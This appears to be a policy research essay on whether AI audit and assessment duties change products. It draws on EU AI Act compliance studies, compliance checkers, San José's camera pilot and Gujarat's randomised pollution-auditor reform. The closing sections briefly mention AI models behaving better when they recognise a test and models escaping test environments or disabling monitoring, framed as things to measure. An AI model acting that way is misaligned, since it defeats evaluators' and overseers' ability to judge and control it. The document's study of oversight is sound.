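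Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act in a relevant way, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,128 included a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some developers declared that they complied, while others told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concluded that the statements were more about who was responsible than about how anyone had complied.

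The study can't establish that this is symbolic compliance, though it looks like it. A developer can meet a requirement without naming the Act, so a card that doesn't mention it does not prove a violation, just as a missing bias audit did not in New York. Many of the cards also describe things to which few of the Act's duties apply. Open-source models below the systemic-risk level, for example, need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The duties for high-risk systems had also not yet taken effect.

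Some evidence suggests that the documentation is thin. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, which found that 3.47% described where the data came from and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

Users did little to enforce the Act. They alleged a violation in fifteen discussions, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

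A few developers linked changes they had made to the Act. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image-generating models, withdrew them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. They also wanted to tidy up their range of models, so the law may only have hastened a decision they would have made anyway. Another developer described a change to the files as "satisfying EU AI Act audit trail requirements". Such notes are the kind of evidence needed to show, at the third level, whether a developer changed the system because of the law. But the study covered 73 million changes, and only 132 of the notes mentioned the Act. Many of those just recorded an edit to a compliance statement.

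### Compliance reports from a questionnaire

A small company that can't afford a lawyer may use a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

They wrote six test cases, including a CV-screening tool much like Tamis's, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter. For each case, they answered the questionnaires of eight checkers, which produced 48 reports. Every checker produced a risk level and a list of duties, but only four identified the user's role under the Act. This omission is serious because providers and deployers have very different duties.

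Average report length ranged from 46 words for one checker to 1,023 for another. Many reports were vague. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". The table shows four of the checkers.

| Checker | Average length | Sentences with hedging | States the user's role | Gives instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Risk Navigator | 120 words | 34% | Yes | Yes |
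| EU AI Act Self-assessment Questionnaire | 325 words | 41% | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission's checker | 335 words | 83% | Yes | No |
| Statworx AI Act Quick Check | 46 words | 92% | No | No |

More than four in five sentences from the Commission's own checker contained hedging, which is a bit embarrassing, though a word count can't distinguish useful caution from evasion. Some hedging is justified because a checker lacks some information about the product. A better report would specify which missing fact caused the doubt and how the answer would change once the user supplied it.

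Ten of the 12 checkers covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the duties that come with that classification, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. So Tamis could find out in ten minutes that its tool is high-risk without learning that it has to test for bias.

None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers made sense. One classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification", although the ban depends on who uses the technology and where. A chatbot-based checker classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer happened to be right, but a company that wants a lower rating could object in the same way.

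Tao and colleagues warn that these tools can create a false sense of compliance, and recommend them only for a first look. They tested the tools, not the companies using them, so their study doesn't show how many people file the report and stop there. A tool could also help as the optimistic account predicts, if an engineer takes a "high-risk" result to her manager.

### San José's cameras

The best-documented change to a project in this literature happened in a city government while the assessment was still under way. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a pilot in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council had told staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle and used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal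 dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in.

The city's privacy office was already working with the research institute Data & Society and community groups on an impact assessment. Many residents feared that the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. The city planned to use this feedback when deciding whether to adopt the technology more widely.

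Then *The Guardian* ran a front-page article on the pilot that raised many of the same concerns, and the public reaction was fierce. The city dropped its plans to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and shifted the pilot to road safety.

Young and Kneese give journalism most of the credit for getting the city to act. Their judgement is fairly credible because they write for the organisation that ran the assessment and had reason to claim the success. But the assessment probably influenced what the city did next. Road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, so when officials needed a new purpose for the cameras, they already had one that people wanted. City staff also told the team that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the concerns in the article.

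The city might have listened to the residents even without the article, though a few months later and with less embarrassment. Young and Kneese suggest that future assessors report directly to senior officials, publish early findings and brief journalists. Briefing journalists could backfire with a private company, which can refuse to let the assessors in next time.

### What a before-and-after study would need

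None of this research measures how often an assessment duty changes a product. To measure that, researchers would have to decide before the duty begins what counts as a change. They might use the share of releases in which the developer altered the design after finding a risk. They would then need version histories, test results and dated meeting notes from before and after the duty began, and people to classify these records without knowing which period each came from.

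Researchers would also need a comparison group, and the EU has unintentionally created a possible one. For eight months from December 2027, the AI Act's duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems but not yet to AI in regulated products. Suppose researchers examine 500 releases from each group before December 2027 and another 500 from each during those eight months. The percentages in the table are invented.

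| Group | Releases changed because of a risk, before | During the eight months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| AI in regulated products | 12% | 20% | +8 points |

The second group improved by 8 points without the duty, so the estimated effect of the duty is 15 − 8 = 7 points. The standard error is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/500 over the four percentages, or about 3.3 points. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 13.5 points, which barely excludes zero. With 100 releases in each cell instead of 500, the margin would be about 14 points either way, and the study could not distinguish a 7-point effect from zero. The real margins would be wider because releases from the same company tend to resemble each other.

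The comparison would be far from perfect. Makers of medical devices already work under safety rules, so they may respond to different pressures than hiring-software companies do. Deng and colleagues also found that companies prepare for laws in advance, so records from November 2027 would already reflect some of the duty's effect. The "before" period should therefore start as early as possible, preferably now. Researchers would also have to separate new systems from old ones, because systems already on sale are exempt.

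Access would probably be the hardest part of such a study. Companies have little reason to show outsiders their failed tests, and the authorities that can demand technical files must keep them confidential. An authority could run the study itself and publish only the totals. It could also interview engineers within a few weeks of each change, while they still remember whether the assessment, a customer or a newspaper prompted it.

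Finally, the researchers would have to test the old and new versions of each product on the same data, because Tamis could record a design change after every assessment and still reject the same people.

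## What pollution control shows about planning duties and auditors

Researchers who study factory pollution have much of what AI researchers lack. They can measure what comes out of a chimney or waste pipe without relying on the plant's own records. They have also had good comparison groups, because some American states required plants to plan how to reduce pollution while others did not, and in the Indian state of Gujarat a random draw decided which plants got a new kind of auditor.

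### American plants that had to write a plan

In the 1990s, 14 states made manufacturing plants plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production process and set its own goals and procedures, an approach Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using records for just over 31,000 plants. She compared changes in releases, so it did not matter if one state's plants were cleaner to begin with. Plants with a planning duty cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds, or about 27 tonnes.

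The process changes are evidence at the third level, that a company altered its practice. Lower releases come close to the fourth, though a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. The main reason to doubt that the laws caused these improvements is that states chose whether to pass them. Plants in states where voters worry about pollution may already have been improving faster.

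Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, got a similar result using differences in when states started their pollution prevention programmes. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that the programmes lowered a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%. The programmes also included technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so the study did not test planning alone. The fees and penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

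An average over 16 years does not show whether the effect lasted. Plants probably made the cheapest improvements first, so a planning duty may well have achieved most in its early years. Bennear's estimate may also be too low. Bui and Kapon found that ideas spread between plants in the same industry, even across state lines, which would have helped her comparison plants too.

Requiring companies to plan can work because looking for improvements costs money, so companies may not look even when the improvements would pay for themselves. A manager may suspect that the plant wastes solvent but have no time to find out where. Coglianese and Nash explain that once the state requires the search, companies tend to make the changes that also save them money. Many participants at the conference they describe doubted that planning alone would lead to expensive changes.

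AI companies probably respond in much the same way. Tamis may well remove its penalty for foreign degrees if it finds that doing so also makes its scores more accurate. But Halden would still lose revenue by postponing a launch, and a duty to plan does not reduce that loss.

### A disclosure duty and a voluntary programme

The release figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that Congress created in 1986. Plants must report what they release but do not have to release less, so the inventory is itself a disclosure duty. Economists disagree about whether it works. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found strong evidence of an effect and two others, one co-written by Bui, that found little or none.

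The Clean Air Act may have caused some of the decline, because chemicals regulated under it account for about half of the reported releases by weight. Researchers who try to separate these chemicals from the rest can misclassify them, because the database labels them badly. All 17 chemicals in one federal programme came under the act, but the database marked only two of them.

The Strategic Goals Program more clearly had little effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it with the metal finishing industry in 1998, and more than 300 firms agreed to improve their management and pursue ambitious targets. These firms reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992. But Jason Johnston, whose study Coglianese and Nash summarise, concluded that the programme had at best a limited effect. Many of the improvements came before 1998, and most metal finishers never joined.

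The programme was voluntary, so its failure does not show that a compulsory duty would fail. But the choice of starting date can make a policy look more effective than it was. If an AI company reported in 2027 how far its safety practices had come since 2023, readers could easily credit California's 2026 law with three years of earlier work.

### The trouble with self-reported releases

Bennear's study and Bui and Kapon's both rely on self-reported data from plants. According to EPA's *RSEI and TRI Emissions Data*, the inventory does not cover all toxic chemicals, so a plant could improve its figures by switching to an unlisted one.

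Plants also do not have to report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses data from Massachusetts to study how this exemption affects the conclusions people draw. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds. A plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900, releases 1,960 and reports nothing. Anyone who treats the missing report as a zero will conclude that releases fell by 100%, when they actually fell by 2%.

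Stricter monitoring could raise or lower reported releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier paper on state programmes, explains that the direction may depend on whether regulators can verify the reports. A lower figure might therefore mean that a plant is polluting less or that it is lying more about its releases.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

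The researchers in Gujarat checked the plants' figures by paying independent engineering colleges to measure the pollution again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that looked fairly strict on paper. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year, took samples of air and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. No audit firm could inspect the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

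But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as New York's employers and the EU's large platforms do. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors must have skipped some of the measurements.

The colleges' repeat checks confirmed this. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of tiny particles and droplets in the air, but the checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously alike. Of these, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of readings from the checks. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, where it passes without looking too good.

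### The Gujarat reform

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
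| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus, from the second year |

To set the bonus, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant. They divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much readings vary, so that they could combine different pollutants. They then averaged the gaps for water and for air:

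accuracy score = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the checks exactly scored 0. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The formula had a small flaw, because an auditor who overreported water pollution and underreported air pollution could still score 0.

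### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, audits were 28.8 percentage points more likely than the repeat checks to show a pollutant within its limit. The reform cut that gap by 23.4 points, or 81%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings from the repeat checks.

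Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within its limit when they audited under the new rules. The reform therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. That is encouraging for AI, where a regulator may have to rely on existing auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the change in air pollution could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the high readings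 were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and remained over the limit. One measure was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use up in waste water. Where the water received no further treatment, the average was 191 milligrams per litre and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams, would still leave an average plant at more than four times the limit.

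These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. So accurate audits changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to act on them. New York's law sets no pass mark, so a similar reform there would probably make audits more truthful but might not lead many employers to drop a biased tool.

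The experiment also cannot show how much of the effect came from who paid the auditor, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. For example, an auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can simply keep the extra money. Some evidence suggests the bonus helped, because reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the bonus began at all those plants at the same time, so its effect was not tested by randomisation.

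Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries, and that the effect could weaken after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### India's new audit rules

India has since adopted part of this design nationally, though not necessarily because of the experiment. The environment ministry issued its Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The rules create a profession of registered auditors and provide for their random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

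But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check compliance. If those auditors are not randomly assigned, they will have the same incentive that corrupted Gujarat's old system. The rules will be a useful replication only if someone repeats a sample of the measurements, preferably in some states before others.

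### Whether anyone can repeat an AI audit

Repeat checks need something that two people can measure in the same way, such as a hiring tool's impact ratio. The ratio is easier to recheck than Gujarat's air samples, which the checkers typically collected about ten days after the auditors did. A repeat check of the ratio would expose a false calculation but not unsuitable data, because both auditors would use the same records.

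Nobody can measure whether catastrophic risk is "low" the way they can measure pollution. If a regulator paid evaluators a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator, they would have a reason to guess the second evaluator's answer. For frontier models, it would be better to limit bonuses to narrow results that someone can check by repeating the test, such as whether Halden's model broke into 16 of 40 simulated networks. A regulator could still choose and pay the people who make the broader judgement, but without the checks that supported the reform in Gujarat.

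### Products that change between audits

A boiler changes little from month to month, but if Tamis updates its tool every month, the version in use will be almost a year newer than the audited one by the time the next yearly audit is due. Software does have one big advantage, which is that Tamis can keep an exact copy of every version, so a checker can test the same thing the auditor tested.

Exact copies don't prevent every kind of cheating. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day. An AI model that recognises a test could similarly behave better during it, even if no one at the company intended this.

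The faster pace of AI development might help researchers study the effects of planning duties. Participants at Coglianese and Nash's conference suggested that the largest effects may not appear until a company designs its next product line. A chemical plant could take years to reach that point, while a frontier developer may reach it in a few months.

### Finding enough auditors

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 auditing firms took part, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. Eleven firms produced the published audits in New York, which is probably enough for random assignment if the fees are good. For frontier models, choosing randomly among METR and two or three similar groups would not add much independence.

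A new evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's internal tools. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors need a long time to get to know a client. The regulator would need a separate team for the repeat checks. Gujarat used colleges that could never compete for the same audits, and the EU's AI Office could perhaps do this for a few tests each year.

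### Harms too rare to count

The pollution result in Gujarat is based on 1,439 readings, but no such data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. If a law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 82% (0.98^10) to about 90% (0.99^10). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

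American regulators similarly require chemical plants to plan against major accidents, partly because these often result from interactions inside a plant that an emissions limit or a piece of equipment would not prevent. One conference participant guessed that the paperwork for one such rule took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year. It is easy to see the time spent each year but not the accidents that planning prevented.

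Researchers can at least count smaller accidents. Coglianese and Nash describe Paul Kleindorfer's analysis of nearly 2,000 chemical accidents among more than 15,000 facilities, which found that regulation, economic conditions and the surrounding community all affected accident rates. Small leaks may have different causes from a disaster like Bhopal, so fewer leaks would not prove that such a disaster had become less likely.

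AI developers could count the times a model escapes its test environment or disables monitoring. If California's allegation of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is right, such events are common enough to study. Every company would have to use the same definition, and a regulator would have to check the counts. A rising count could be a good sign at first, if it came from better monitoring.
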